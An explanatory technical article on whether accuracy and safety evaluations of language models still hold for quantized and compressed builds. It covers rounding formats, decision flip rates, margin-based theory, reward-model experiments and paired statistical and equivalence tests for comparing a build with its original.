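# Do safety and accuracy evaluations carry over to quantized and compressed models?

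## What compression does to a model and what it means for a result to carry over

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller or reduces the computation needed to run it. A large language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers set during training that the model multiplies with its input to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Quantization, the most widely used form, rounds these numbers to a small set of values so that storing them or computing with them takes fewer bits. Pruning deletes some of the weights, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

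The main reason to compress a model is to save memory. Yuan, Shang and colleagues (2024) calculate in *LLM Inference Unveiled* that a model with 13 billion weights takes up about 26 GB at 16 bits per weight. That is more than most consumer graphics cards hold. Compression can also make a model faster, because while it generates text, the hardware often spends more time fetching weights from memory than multiplying them. The documentation for the *quantize* tool in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers, lists figures for Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model with eight billion weights. A popular 4-bit format shrinks the file from 14.96 to 4.58 GiB and raises generation speed from about 29 to 72 tokens per second.

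Evaluators often test the full-precision model, or original, meaning the model in the number format its developer released or evaluated it in, today usually 16-bit. Their results are for that file, but people often run a build, which is one compressed copy made by one method, with one set of settings, for one runtime. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, observes that most llama.cpp deployments rely on quantized files rather than full-precision ones, and that new formats reach users more through community discussion and third-party conversions than through peer-reviewed evaluation.

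Someone with no connection to the developer can make a build with one command or on a web page that does the conversion, and may not disclose the settings. The llama.cpp tool can keep the output layer at higher precision, use sample text to find out which weights matter most, or quantize an already quantized file, an option that carries a warning about severe loss of quality. Two builds of the same model can therefore have the same format name but contain different weights.

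### Number formats and rounding

The 16-bit formats are floating-point, which means each number has its own exponent and neighbouring values are closer together nearer zero. In BF16, the most common of these formats, values near 0.33 are about 0.002 apart. Formats with eight bits or fewer have too little range or resolution, so a group of weights shares a scale, a single number that the program multiplies each weight by when it uses them.

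| Format | Bits per element | Values an element can take, before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | floating-point with a sign, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits; needs no scale |
| FP8 | 8 | floating-point with 4 exponent and 3 fraction bits, or 5 and 2 |
| INT8 | 8 | whole numbers from −128 to 127 |
| INT4 | 4 | whole numbers from −8 to 7 |
| NF4 | 4 | 16 unevenly spaced levels, densest near zero, where most trained weights lie |
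| MXFP4 | 4 | 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6 |

The four weights 0.70, −0.21, 0.06 and 0.33 can be stored in INT4 with a scale of 0.1, because the largest weight is 0.70 and the largest code is 7. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the codes 7, −2, 1 and 3. The file keeps these codes and the scale. To use the weights, the program multiplies each code by the scale and gets 0.70, −0.20, 0.10 and 0.30. The errors (rebuilt value minus original) are 0, +0.01, +0.04 and −0.03. In general, with scale *s*, a weight *w* becomes *s* × round(*w*/*s*), and the size of the error is at most *s*/2 as long as the code stays within range.

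Real blocks are longer. Q4_0, one of llama.cpp's older formats, uses blocks of 32 weights and stores one scale per block and a code from −8 to 7 for each weight, as Kurt describes. Short blocks help because a large weight raises the scale for its whole block, so the other weights in it are rounded more coarsely. If the first weight in the four-weight example had been 7.0 instead of 0.70, the scale would have been 1.0 and the other three weights would all have been rounded to zero.

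MXFP4 rounds the same four weights differently. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (Darvish Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the conversion. Each block of 32 elements shares a scale, which must be a power of two and is determined by the size of the largest weight. When the largest weight is 0.70, the scale is 0.125. The scaled weights are 5.6, −1.68, 0.48 and 2.64, which round to the nearest permitted values of 6, −1.5, 0.5 and 3. Converted back to the original scale, the errors are +0.05, +0.0225, +0.0025 and +0.045. MXFP4 makes its largest error on 0.70, which INT4 reproduced exactly, but it is nearly right on 0.06, which INT4 missed by two thirds of its value. Both formats are "4-bit", but they produce different errors on the same weights.

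The nominal bit width doesn't quite determine the size either. The usual measure is bits per weight, the average storage for each weight including the scales. *MXCode* (2026), a paper on compressing such formats further, calculates this as element bits plus scale bits divided by block size, which for MXFP4 is 4 + 8/32 = 4.25. NVIDIA's NVFP4 has the same elements but a finer scale for every 16 of them, and comes to 4.5. The llama.cpp format Q4_K_M, nominally 4-bit, averages 4.89 on Llama-3.1-8B, and the 8-bit Q8_0 averages 8.50.

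### What distinguishes one build from another

The worked INT4 example used round-to-nearest, the simplest method, which rounds each weight independently. GPTQ works through the network layer by layer and tries to preserve each layer's output on a sample of text, called the calibration set. After rounding 0.06 up to 0.10, it might lower the neighbouring 0.33 slightly to compensate before rounding that too, if the inputs to the two weights tend to rise together. AWQ protects the small share of weights that have a disproportionate effect on the layer's output because they multiply large inputs. It rescales the channels containing these weights before rounding so that they lose less precision. The rounded values that GPTQ and AWQ choose depend on the calibration text.

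GGUF, by contrast, is llama.cpp's file format, and it supports a range of quantized number formats. The older ones, such as Q4_0 and Q8_0, divide weights into blocks of 32. The newer "K-quants", such as Q4_K_M, group weights into super-blocks of 256 and store scales for smaller groups inside them. A single file can mix formats. The *llama.cpp* guide in the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models recommends such mixtures because they reduce rounding error considerably for slightly more storage.

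Methods also differ in which numbers they round. In the common shorthand that Yuan and colleagues use, W4 means 4-bit weights with everything else left at 16 bits. W4A4 adds 4-bit activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for each input. W4KV4 has 4-bit weights and a 4-bit key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The maker of a build rounds its weights once, and anyone with the file can inspect the result. Activations and cache entries exist only while the model runs, so their rounding depends on the input and the server's settings. Two operators with identical files can therefore serve models that behave differently.

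Hardware also affects how a compressed model computes. If a chip cannot multiply in the format the weights are stored in, the program first converts them back to a wider format. NVIDIA's H100, for example, has no INT4 arithmetic. Newer chips such as NVIDIA's Blackwell and AMD's MI350X multiply MXFP4 numbers directly, according to *CertiSum* (2026), a paper on making such arithmetic reproducible. Even then, two implementations that both follow the standard can return different bits for identical inputs.

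Most builds come from post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model without further training. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the model trains or fine-tunes, so that the weights adapt to it. This usually loses less accuracy at very low precision, but it is often too expensive for models with billions of weights. The training data and objective also change the model in ways that rounding alone does not.

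Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, while structured pruning removes whole neurons or layers. Distillation departs furthest from the original model because it trains a smaller "student" model on the larger one's outputs. The student has its own weights, which need not correspond to the larger model's, but one can still put the same questions to both models and compare their answers.

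### Four senses of carrying over

"The evaluation carries over to the 4-bit version" can mean at least four things, each of which needs different evidence: the rate is the same, the individual answers are the same, the ranking of models is the same, or a safety conclusion still holds.

The rate may be accuracy, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, or any other percentage over a set of test items. The shift is the net change in this rate between the original and a build, measured on the same items. The flip rate is the share of items whose outcome differs between the original and the build, in either direction. An invented example with 1,000 questions shows how much the shift and the flip rate can differ.

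| | Build right | Build wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| Original wrong | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Both models score 70%. The shift is (50 − 50)/1,000, or zero, and the flip rate is (50 + 50)/1,000, or 10%. Gains and losses cancel in the shift but add up in the flip rate, so the shift can never be larger than the flip rate. A low flip rate therefore guarantees similar scores, but models with similar scores can still differ on many individual answers.

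This cancellation happens in practice. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared six quantization schemes with 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Only an 8-bit GPTQ build, with 16-bit activations, showed negligible flips. Milder changes also flip answers. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, a study of models that choose among fixed options, report that merging a fine-tuned add-on into the weights, or quantizing the weights, flips 0.4 to 1.1% of top-ranked decisions without changing accuracy. That would be roughly 1,200 to 3,400 of the 307,900 decisions in their benchmark. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues found the same pattern in bias tests, where up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased while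 aggregate scores did not change.

Flip rates from different studies are not always comparable, because authors count different things. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another; counting them on multiple-choice tests would raise their figures by a further 20 to 40%. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counts tokens instead of answers: the share of positions in a text at which the model's most probable next token changes. (Felicio relates this to total variation, a distance between the two models' probability distributions, and Dutta and colleagues find that flips concentrate where the original's margin, the lead of its preferred option over the next, was small.)

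Whether flips matter depends on how the model is used. Someone measuring a model's skill at school mathematics needs only its accuracy rate, but a company that has checked the model's replies case by case, or stores them for reuse, needs the answers themselves to stay the same. Flips also matter in safety testing, because a compressed model may refuse exactly as many requests as the original but refuse different ones, and the requests it newly answers may be more dangerous than those it newly refuses.

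If model A leads model B, the gap after compression equals the old gap plus the change in A's score minus the change in B's. The order therefore survives equal losses of any size, but it can reverse if A loses more than B. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues report such a reversal between two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-18. At 32 bits, ResNet-50 led with 77.40% accuracy against 70.79%. After direct rounding of weights and activations to MXFP4, it trailed with 42.39% against 48.77%. A post-training method that uses calibration data restored the order (69.99% against 67.40%), and fine-tuning with simulated rounding restored the full gap (74.86% against 67.19%). Direct rounding to four bits greatly reduces the accuracy of such networks, and carefully compressed language models seldom lose as much. Gaps between language models can still narrow, though. In *ACE-Compression*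 (2026), DeepSeek-V2-Lite led Llama-3.1-8B by 5.1 points on exam knowledge before compression and by 2.8 points after AWQ.

Comparisons across models can also mislead when the models use different types of quantized build. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama and Qwen models kept nearly all their accuracy at 8 bits, while GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, lost up to 57.4%. But the Llama and Qwen models were GPTQ builds, and GPT-OSS-20B was a GGUF build, possibly calibrated only on English, as the paper acknowledges. The loss may therefore be due to the build rather than the model.

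A safety conclusion usually has the form of a threshold: the model complies with no more than some percentage of harmful requests. Whether it still holds after compression depends on how far below the limit the original model was, as well as on how much the rate shifts. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B and three quantized builds of it on 300 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model ought to refuse. A second language model labelled the replies. The original complied with 14.67% of the requests, the INT8 build with 13.33%, the AWQ build with 11.00% and the INT4 build with 19.00%. All four would pass under a limit of 20%, but under a limit of 15% the INT4 build would fail, having complied with 13 more requests than the original. They conclude that developers must audit safeguards again after quantization. With 300 requests, sampling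 error on a rate of this size is about four percentage points either way, so this test can't establish whether even the original meets a 15% limit.

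## Theory: how a small error in the weights becomes a changed decision

A model that chooses between options scores each one and picks the option with the highest score. Rounding the weights changes all the scores a little, but the choice changes only if a different option then scores highest. That depends on the margin between the original top score and the others, and on the error that rounding adds to that margin.

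### The additive-noise model

In the INT4 example, rounding moved each weight by at most half the scale. Removing one bit roughly doubles the scale, because half as many values cover the same range. The typical error in a weight therefore doubles too, according to the theory section of *QuantiBias* (2026), a benchmark of bias in quantized models.

These errors pass through the network's layers to the scores. An error has a larger effect if the weight multiplies large inputs, so *QAM-W* (2026), which proposes a quantization method, tracks the error in each layer's output instead of the error in the weights. The margin at the end of the network combines a very large number of such errors, some raising it and some lowering it. If they are roughly independent, their sum follows a bell curve centred on zero.

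Let *m* be the original margin and ε the error, so that the margin after rounding is *m* + ε. The decision flips when ε is large enough, and points the right way, to carry the margin past zero. If ε follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the probability of this is

P(flip) = Φ(−|*m*|/σ),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

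Suppose σ is 0.5. A decision with a margin of 1.0 is two standard deviations from a tie, so its probability of flipping is Φ(−2), or about 2.3%. With a margin of 0.25, the distance is half a standard deviation and the probability is Φ(−0.5), or about 31%. With one bit fewer, σ would be about 1.0 and these probabilities would rise to 16% and 40%, while an exact tie flips half the time at any σ.

The flip rate over a whole test depends on how many decisions lie close to a tie. If margins near zero are evenly spread, with a share ρ of all decisions per unit of margin, summing the formula over all margins gives a flip rate of about 0.4 × ρ × σ. For example, if σ is 0.5 and 10% of decisions have margins below 1.0, about 2% of decisions flip. The build determines σ, but ρ depends on the original model and the test questions, so the same build can have a higher flip rate on hard questions than on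 easy ones.

In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) measured this difference on Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that reads a text and picks one of several named options. On questions like those in its training data, 4% of its decisions had a margin below 1, and rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of them. On questions from four public benchmarks, 59% of its decisions had a margin below 1, and the same rounding changed 21.4% of all decisions.

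Flips concentrate at small margins. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026), an image classifier with weights rounded to 6 bits changed 3.4% of its decisions overall and 16.9% in the fifth of decisions with the smallest margins, so nearly all the flips were in that fifth. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested the formula on LLaDA and Dream, two language models that fill in several positions of a text at once. Among decisions with a margin below 0.1, 47% flipped on LLaDA and 51% on Dream, close to the 50% that an error with no preferred direction would produce. The Gaussian curve differed from the observed flip rates by 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points on average, but σ had been fitted to those same flips, which is an easier test than predicting flips from a σ measured separately.

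### A test on reward models

A reward model is trained to score the quality of a reply. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and to pick the best of several candidate replies. Each decision compares two scores, so a researcher can calculate the margin and the error directly from the scores of the original model and the compressed build.

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using four 4-bit methods: NF4, GPTQ, FP4 (a floating-point format) and round-to-nearest INT4. The main test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of replies in which one reply is known to be better. Quantization changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions. The NF4 version of a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B scored 88.38%, against 88.41% for the original, but decided 119 pairs differently. It got 60 pairs wrong that the original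 got right, and 59 right that the original got wrong.

To test the formula, Shewale and colleagues estimated σ on half the pairs, as the standard deviation of the difference between the build's margins and the original's. They then predicted the flip rate on the other half. Some of the results were:

| Reward model and method | σ | Predicted flips | Observed flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, NF4 | 1.58 | 11.76% | 7.47% |
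| Qwen3-0.6B, INT4 | 2.31 | 15.73% | 12.46% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NF4 | 0.87 | 7.29% | 3.77% |
| Qwen3-8B, NF4 | 1.00 | 2.13% | 1.21% |
| Qwen3-8B, INT4 | 1.31 | 2.95% | 1.35% |

The formula ranks the models in roughly the right order but predicts too many flips in all 30 combinations of reward model and method. Shewale and colleagues do not explain the excess. The formula is better at predicting where flips occur. In every combination, at least 88.9% of the flips occurred at margins below 2σ, the range they call the vulnerability window.

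Small models make more of their decisions inside this window. Under NF4, 24.9% of Qwen3-0.6B's decisions fell inside it, compared with 7.0% of Qwen3-8B's. The larger model's smaller error explains only part of this difference. In the table, its σ is about a third lower, but the ratio of σ to the spread of its margins is more than two thirds lower (0.10, compared with 0.34). Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from wider margins. It separates good replies from bad ones more clearly, so the same error changes fewer of its decisions.

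The Gaussian assumption fails for some generative judges, which are general chat models asked which of two replies, A or B, is better. Their margin is the difference between the scores for the two verdicts. For the INT4 build of Qwen2.5-3B, the formula predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Judges flipped decisions with margins of three to five σ. Gaussian errors would almost never be that large, so large errors must be much more common in these models than the formula assumes.

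Even for reward models, the useful part of the theory is the margin, not the Gaussian curve. Any rule that ranks comparisons by margin identifies the same ones as at risk of flipping. For estimating the flip rate on similar data, counting flips on 200 problems worked better than the Gaussian formula, with an average error of 0.99 percentage points against 2.35. But when Shewale and colleagues applied estimates from RewardBench to a set of deliberately misleading maths solutions, the formula was off by 0.59 points and the RewardBench flip rate by 3.40, because the new comparisons had different margins. A simple logistic curve fitted to the margins did about as well as the Gaussian. An evaluator therefore needs the original model's margins on both tests to carry a flip rate from one to the other.

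The study also tested best-of-64 selection, a common use of reward models in which a language model writes 64 candidate solutions to a problem and the reward model picks one. The RewardBench scores of the Llama-3.2-1B reward model and its NF4 build differed by 0.03 points, but the two picked different candidates on 50.3% of 1,000 maths problems, or 34.5% when ties are left out. Both figures are far above the 4% of RewardBench pairs that flipped, presumably because the best few of 64 candidates often have nearly equal scores. Most of the differing picks gave the same final answer, which changed on only 4.5% of problems. Across six combinations of model and method, the builds changed 14.6 to 65.7% of selections (without ties) and 2.6 to 9.6% of final answers. In most cases, the experiment couldn't establish whether the original or the build selected better.

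### Total variation, KL divergence and token flips

A language model makes a decision at every token, and reports on compressed models often summarise the change in these decisions as a single distance between the original's probabilities and the compressed model's. Felicio tested how such a distance relates to the token flip rate, the share of tokens on which the two models' predictions differ. The study covered 802 altered copies of 19 models, made in nine ways that included rounding, pruning and adding random noise. Each copy and its original read identical text and predicted the next token at each position (teacher forcing). The flip rate was close to the average total variation, which is one such distance. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A compressed model with an average total variation of 0.04 can therefore be expected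 to change about 4% of tokens.

The margin model helps explain why the ratio is close to one. Suppose only two tokens compete at each position, margins are evenly spread, and rounding moves every margin by a small amount *d*, up or down with equal chance. Half of these moves are towards a tie, and they flip the decisions with margins below *d*, so the flip rate is ρ*d*/2. The moves also shift probability between the two tokens, most at near-ties and less where one token clearly leads. This shift, the total variation, also averages ρ*d*/2 over all positions. In real text, margins bunch up near zero, which adds flips, and tokens outside the top two gain and lose probability, which adds total variation. Felicio found that these two effects largely cancel.

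KL divergence behaves differently because it grows with the square of a small error. It is zero when two distributions are identical and can't go below zero, so it is flat at that point, like the bottom of a bowl. *QAM-W* derives the same result for quantized models: the term proportional to the error vanishes, and the leading term is quadratic. Take a model that gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and suppose that rounding narrows the gap between their scores:

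| Reduction in the score gap | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.0012 |
| 0.2 | 0.049 | 0.0049 |

Doubling the error doubles the total variation but quadruples the KL divergence. The flip rate grows in proportion to the error, so it grows roughly with the square root of KL. When KL improves, the flip rate therefore falls by a smaller percentage. Felicio compared quantization-aware builds of Google's Gemma 3 models with ordinary post-training ones. The quantization-aware builds had 29 to 57% of the ordinary builds' KL, but 55 to 77% of their flip rate.

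The square root applies to each token's KL, but reports usually give only the average KL, and the square root of an average generally differs from the average of the square roots. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, while in another text a tenth of the tokens have a KL of 0.1 and the rest have a KL of zero. Both texts have an average KL of 0.01, but the average square root is 0.1 for the first and 0.032 for the second, so the second should have only about a third as many flips.

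Felicio found this effect in real text. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model is nearly certain of most tokens, and a few tokens account for most of the divergence. The average of the square roots of the per-token divergences was 0.38 times the square root of the average divergence, compared with 0.75 on ordinary prose. Mainly for this reason, the number of flips per unit of root KL varied about fourfold across models and texts.

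KL still ranks copies of the same original model correctly almost every time if they are measured on the same text. Among pairs of such copies whose flip rates (the share of tokens that changed) differed by at least 10%, the copy with the lower KL had more flips in only 0.2% of cases. When Felicio compared copies across different models and texts, this rose to 10.8% for KL, against 1.3% for total variation. Someone choosing between two copies using KL figures from separate reports would therefore pick the one with more flips about one time in nine.

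Total variation has limits too. The only strict guarantee in Felicio's paper is that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the gap in probability between the top two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, a total variation below 0.1 can't change the choice. That guarantee would allow several times as many flips as compression produces, so the ratio near one is only an observed pattern. The ratio fell to 0.91 on code for Mistral-Nemo-12B, a model new to the study.

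Khan and Tiwari found a larger departure. For rounded weights, the ratio was 0.92 on questions like Laya's training data but 1.83 on the public benchmarks. They suggest that the many near-ties on those benchmarks explain the difference, but they did not test this. The relation did not hold at all when they deleted layers, which can change probabilities a lot without changing the leading option.

### Do margins shrink?

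Under the additive-noise model, the error doesn't depend on the margin. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose that it does in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, a study of 16 language models. As Khan and Tiwari summarise it, the margin after quantization is roughly *c* × *m* + *b*, with *c* usually below one, and this line predicts flip rates. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, also cites the study as finding that quantization shrinks margins rather than adding random noise, and affects some kinds of decision more than others.

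Shrinkage alone can't flip a decision. If *c* is 0.8 and *b* is zero, margins of 1.0 and 0.25 become 0.8 and 0.2, and neither decision changes. A flip requires either a negative offset *b* or some random error. With *b* at −0.3, the margin of 0.25 becomes −0.1 and the decision flips, while the margin of 1.0 falls to 0.5. An offset pushes all near-ties in the same direction, whereas noise alone flips about half of them.

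There is evidence that quantization shrinks margins. *HiFA4* (2026) studied 4-bit arithmetic in attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. Direct rounding moved the distribution of margins towards zero, even on questions that the original and both 4-bit versions answered correctly. In the smallest reward model that Shewale and colleagues tested, INT4 reduced a margin of 1.0 to about 0.6 on average. However, a statistical model with separate terms for shrinkage, offset and noise predicted flips on new comparisons better than one with noise alone in only 17 of 30 cases.

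Other measurements are evidence against a systematic push towards a tie. At positions with small margins in 372 compressed copies, Felicio found that errors lowered the margin about as often as they raised it (the median share of downward moves was 50.4%). Khan and Tiwari tested the proposal directly on Laya and found that *c* stayed between 0.95 and 1.01 when they rounded the weights. Instead, the margins fell by a roughly constant amount at each precision, which was 0.02 at 8 bits, 0.43 at 4 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits. The noise around the fitted line grew as the number of bits fell. However, half of Laya's margins on its familiar questions were above 5.7, so its near-ties had little influence on the line.

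Most of these findings are compatible. If quantization shrinks every margin by 40%, a margin of 5 loses 2, but a margin of 0.1 loses only 0.04, which is negligible beside a random error of 0.5. Shrinkage can therefore be large for confident decisions and still have little effect on near-ties, where most flips occur. That would explain why Felicio saw no tilt at small margins and why adding shrinkage seldom improved the predictions for reward models. Shrinkage could matter more if something else later disturbs the model, because confident decisions would then have smaller margins.

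Refusal has been harder to predict. The first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether a chat model refuses. Kaya reports that Razan and Shivam (2026) added random noise, equally strong in all directions, to a model's weights and compared its effect on the first token with that of real 4-bit rounding. Rounding broke more refusals than the noise predicted, but the ones that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model.

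Shewale and colleagues predicted too many flips rather than too few, but they measured σ on the quantized model itself. An estimate from random noise can miss features specific to the rounding error, and Kaya's own experiments suggest that those features determine shifts in refusal.

### Harmful flips and changed answers

The margin model predicts that rounding error with no preferred direction can still shift a model toward its less common decision. If a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and rounding flips 5% of decisions on each side, 45 refusals become compliance and 5 compliant replies become refusals. The model then complies with 140 requests instead of 100. *QuantiBias* applies this reasoning to models that mostly decline to endorse biased content, and predicts that endorsement rises as the number of bits falls.

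Correct and incorrect decisions need not flip at the same rate, though. Among the reward-model comparisons inside the vulnerability window, the original models' incorrect decisions were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to flip as their correct ones. Most decisions in the window were correct, so many of the flips were still of correct decisions.

Shewale and colleagues also gave reward models 1,260 maths problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones written to be persuasive. In the four smaller Skywork models they tested, NF4 caused 73 harmful flips and 35 helpful ones. In two GRM models, it caused 13 harmful flips and 41 helpful ones. The same format made the Skywork models more likely to prefer a wrong solution and the GRM models less likely to. The theoretical model doesn't explain this difference, because neither σ nor the size of the margins indicates which will happen.

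The flip rate does not determine the loss of accuracy either. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL divergence on maths problems and nearly the same flip rate. The copy made by deleting the smallest weights lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the copy made with Wanda, a method that also takes the inputs into account, gained 4.8.

The rate of token flips is also a poor guide to how many complete replies will change. Under teacher forcing, the build continues from the original's text after each flip, but in ordinary use it continues from its own changed token. If 2% of tokens flipped independently, only about 2% of 200-token replies would contain no flip. In practice flips cluster, so more replies than that are unchanged, and many altered replies still reach the same answer.

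The tokens most likely to flip can be ones that change the course of the reasoning. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that, on maths problems, the divergence between quantized and original models correlated strongly (0.92) with the original's uncertainty about the next token. Where the original is uncertain, a small error can make the quantized model write "Wait" or "But" and start a new line of reasoning instead of finishing the current one. A per-token distance counts this as one flip, the same as replacing a word with a synonym.

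## Measuring the difference between a compressed model and its original

If an original model complies with 10% of harmful requests and its 4-bit version complies with 12%, quantization may have weakened refusal. Chance, a faulty judge or a different server could also explain the gap. Differences between a model and its compressed version are often this small, so the method of comparison matters.

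### Paired tests

In a paired comparison, both models answer the same prompts and the evaluator compares the outcomes prompt by prompt. Both runs should use the same decoding settings, judge and chat template (the text and markers that software adds around a user's message). Llama's template, for example, includes a date, which Kaya kept constant so that runs on different days were comparable.

The runtime should match as well. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, measured 18% accuracy for a 4-bit build of Llama-3.3-70B and 57% for the original. They ran both in vLLM, a popular program for serving models. When they spot-checked the build in a different program, the loss was much smaller, so they suspect a bug in vLLM.

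Suppose that a model and its 4-bit build both answer 1,000 harmful requests, with these results:

| | Build refuses | Build complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Original complies | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The shift in compliance is +2.0 points and the flip rate is 6%. The exact McNemar test uses only the 60 flips, of which 40 went towards compliance and 20 towards refusal. If quantization favored neither direction, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.013. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the shift is statistically significant.

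An interval shows how large the true shift might be. With *b* flips in one direction, *c* in the other and *n* prompts, the standard error of the shift is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*,

which is 0.77 points here. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, from +0.7 to +3.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, from +0.5 to +3.5.

An evaluator who knew only the totals, 100 and 120, would have to treat them as two independent samples. The standard error would then be 1.4 points and the 95% interval −0.7 to +4.7, so the same shift would no longer be significant. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times as large as it should be for typical benchmark results (about 50% accuracy and 10% flips).

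A one-sided version of the test, which checks only for accuracy losses, was applied to six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. An FP8 build of Llama-3.1-8B flipped 8.7% of outcomes, but its accuracy was 0.04 points higher than the original's. Running the original weights with an 8-bit key-value cache and 8-bit attention flipped 9.0% of outcomes and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, a loss that chance would produce about twice in 100,000 tests. Because the flip rates are nearly equal, a rule that rejects builds above some flip rate would treat the two alike.

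Prompts on which two models always agree make such a test longer without adding information. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of a benchmark called MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its replies, and found 5,604 questions on which the outcome never changed. Without these questions, the test still included 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that 4-bit weights caused. The shorter test is suitable only for detecting a change, because accuracy on it no longer reflects accuracy on the whole benchmark.

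### Equivalence tests

A statistically significant shift may still be too small to matter. To check whether it is, the evaluator sets an equivalence margin before testing and then runs two one-sided tests (TOST). With a margin of 5 points, one test must rule out a true shift of +5 or more, and the other a true shift of −5 or less. At the 5% level, both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between −5 and +5.

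The worked example passes because its interval of +0.7 to +3.3 lies between −5 and +5. The build therefore differs significantly from the original but is equivalent to it within 5 points. The example would fail with a margin of 3 points. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar, real case that does not involve compression. Running models inside ReAct, a loop of reasoning steps and actions, changed their measured safety significantly (p = 0.017 after correction for multiple tests), but the change was equivalent to zero within 2 points.

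A fixed margin allows a larger relative change when the base rate is lower. In the worked example, a five-point margin would let compliance rise by half, from 10% to 15%. If the original model complied with only 2% of requests, the same margin would let compliance more than triple, to 7%. Researchers must also choose the margin before seeing the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that its results would pass, so it claims only to have ruled out larger effects, not to have established equivalence.

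Failing to find a significant difference does not establish equivalence either. If the example had only 100 prompts, with 4 flips towards compliance and 2 towards refusal, the shift and flip rate would be the same as before. The p-value would be 0.69, so the test would not show a difference, but the 90% interval would run from about −2 to +6 points, which is too wide to establish equivalence.

Small tests of real models have the same problem. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool use in Polish, compares an 8-bit and a 3-bit build of a 7-billion-parameter model on 67 tasks. The 3-bit build solved 8 tasks that the 8-bit build failed, and failed 7 that the 8-bit build solved. The p-value for the difference is 1.000, the highest possible, but the 90% interval from these counts runs from about −8 to +11 points. The 3-bit build could therefore be about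 8 points worse.

The number of prompts needed depends on the flip rate *f* and the margin *m*, both written as fractions. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the formula

*n* = 6.18 × *f* / *m*²

for an 80% chance of passing when the true shift is zero. This is too optimistic. An estimate can miss the margin at either end, and allowing for both reduces the chance of passing to about 60%. An 80% chance requires a constant of about 8.56, or 39% more prompts. With a flip rate of 6%, that means 206 prompts for a margin of 5 points, 1,285 for 2 points and 5,139 for 1 point. A true shift other than zero would raise these numbers further.

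Harder benchmarks do not necessarily need more questions. At a margin of 2 points, Singh's formula requires 2,164 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but only 749 from GPQA, a harder set of science questions. The typical flip rates were 14% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA.

Few developers report enough for a reader to apply such a test. Singh examined 16 claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with question-by-question results for the tasks it covered. Singh does not conclude that any of the claims is false.

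### Null builds

Some outcomes change even when nothing important about the model has changed. An evaluator can measure how many by testing a null build, which can be an 8-bit build expected to behave like the original or the original run again on another server. Kübler and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with itself in four ways. Repeating the same command flipped 1.3% of outcomes, and changing the program, number of GPUs or type of GPU flipped 2.4 to 2.8%. None of the four runs showed a significant loss of accuracy. Kaya's 8-bit builds changed the judged label of 3 to 10% of prompts, also without a significant shift.

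McNemar's test already allows for flips that are equally likely in both directions, because they widen the interval without moving its centre. The null build helps evaluators interpret the flip rate. If 6% of outcomes flip at 4 bits and 5% flip in the null build, most of the flips may have nothing to do with 4-bit rounding. A large shift in the null build may come from a mistake, so the evaluator should check for differences in the template, settings or software before attributing the shift to lower precision.

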